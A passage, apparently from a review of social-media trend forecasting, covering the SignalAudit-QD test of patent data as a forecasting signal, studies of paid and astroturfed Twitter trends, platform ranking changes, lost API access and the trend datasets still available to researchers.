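Rafe and colleagues released SignalAudit-QD to check whether an extra signal improves a forecast. They tried to improve forecasts of searches for 20 AI-related terms by adding counts of newly published AI patents. Patents are not a social media signal, but the same method would work for posts, saves or product reviews.

Two models were fitted for each month from 2020 to 2023, identical except that one included patent data. Both used the same past months, search history and settings. This gave 960 pairs of forecasts. Adding the patent data improved 421 forecasts, worsened 431 and left 108 unchanged.

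Adding patents changed the average error by +0.0012 points, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to +0.039. This does not show a benefit, because the interval includes zero. It also doesn't show that the two models are equally accurate, because the interval extends beyond 0.03 points (1% of the persistence error) in both directions. Adding patents could still make the forecasts slightly better or worse.

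To find out how small an effect the test could detect, Rafe and colleagues added four artificial effects of known size to the search data, linked to changes in patent numbers. The test detected only the largest. A result of "no clear improvement" from this test is therefore weak evidence that a signal is useless. Most studies of online signals don't include such a check, so their negative results are hard to interpret.

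The study also shows how an improvement that comes from changing the model can be wrongly attributed to a signal. The table gives the average errors of a model that predicts how far the next value will move from last month's. The model's penalty setting determines how close its forecasts stay to simple persistence.

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 2.953 |
| Without patents, original penalty | 2.977 |
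| With patents, new penalty | 2.948 |
| Without patents, new penalty | 2.943 |

The last row shows that the new penalty produced the improvement, and that the model was slightly better without patents. Someone who saw only the first three rows could credit patents with reducing the model's error by 1% and helping it beat persistence.

Rafe and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not fully recreate the past. They downloaded the search data in 2026, and the patent classifications also date from after many of the forecasts.

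### Paid and fake trends

Forecasters who rely on counts of posts usually assume the posts reflect real interest. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media*, tested whether software could tell paid trends from ordinary ones. They used 75 hashtags that advertisers had paid Twitter to promote in early 2013 and 852 that had trended without payment. The number of tweets often rose and fell in similar ways for both, so counts alone were a poor guide to which trends were paid.

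The system for detecting promoted hashtags used hundreds of measures of the users, wording and timing. Its AUC was about 0.75 when a hashtag began to trend and above 0.95 later. The early score is the relevant one for a forecaster, and it is low because only about 15% of the tweets came before the hashtag trended. The promoted hashtags covered four months and the others only two weeks, so the system may also have learned differences between the periods. Some apparent mistakes were reasonable. For example, the system labelled "#madmen" as promoted, and the television series had been advertising the hashtag outside Twitter.

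Twitter labelled paid trends, but other campaigns hide their origin. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) studied fake trends created by networks of accounts that deleted their posts soon afterwards. The researchers found more than 19,000 such trends, which made up at least 47% of the top five daily trends in Turkey and at least 20% of the top ten global trends. In a later revision, they reported that the attacks were still going on in February 2021, after they had notified Twitter twice.

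Such trends can make a forecasting method look accurate when it isn't. If a method predicts that a phrase will reach the trending list and a fake campaign puts it there, the prediction counts as a success, even though few people care about the phrase. A model trained on the list will also learn to classify phrases from fake campaigns as popular. Nikolov's test used trends from June 2012, three years before the earliest such attack that Elmas and colleagues found, so its results might not have held for Turkey in 2019.

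Removing the fake trends isn't always the right solution. One fake trend was an advertisement for a café, which nobody else picked up. Another was a slogan for a candidate in Istanbul's 2019 election, which popular users adopted and spread to a wide audience. Like a sponsored Pinterest trend, the slogan became popular partly because someone had promoted it. A forecaster would need to estimate how many real people joined in after the promotion started, which the platform's list doesn't show.

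### Changes to ranking and data access

Platforms also change how far posts spread. In January 2018, for example, Facebook announced that it would show users more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and publishers. Such a change can make a forecast wrong even if people's tastes stay the same. In the Hawkes model, lowering the average number of further posts each post triggers from 0.8 to 0.6 halves the total. If a new ranking rule had this effect, a model trained before the change would forecast twice as many posts as appeared.

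Since 2023, outsiders have also lost much of the data they would need to notice such changes. In February 2023, Twitter announced the end of free access to its API, the interface researchers used to collect tweets. Reddit began charging for heavy use of its API that July. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, though it offers approved researchers a replacement, the Meta Content Library. Several of the best-known Twitter studies, including those by Nikolov, Weng, Kong and Varol, used a 10% sample of all tweets, which few outsiders could afford to collect now.

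Some data remain available for research on trends.

| Data | Coverage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Google Trends website | Searches since 2004 | Values differ between downloads |
| Google Trends API | Last five years, on one scale | Google admits only selected testers |
| GoogleTrendArchive | Trending searches in 125 countries, November 2024 to January 2026 | No later data |
| SignalAudit-QD | Two dated downloads of 20 search terms | American searches about AI only |
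| Wikipedia page views | Visits to each article | The newest topics have no article |

Since October 2025, European Union rules have also let approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms. The research must concern risks to society, such as threats to elections or public health, so a study of sneaker sales would probably not qualify.

Companies can still use their own sales records and buy social media data, but they should save a dated copy of whatever they use. For example, testing a forecasting method on the trends of late 2026 requires a copy of Google's Trending Now list saved at the time, because the archive that Urman and colleagues built stops in January.
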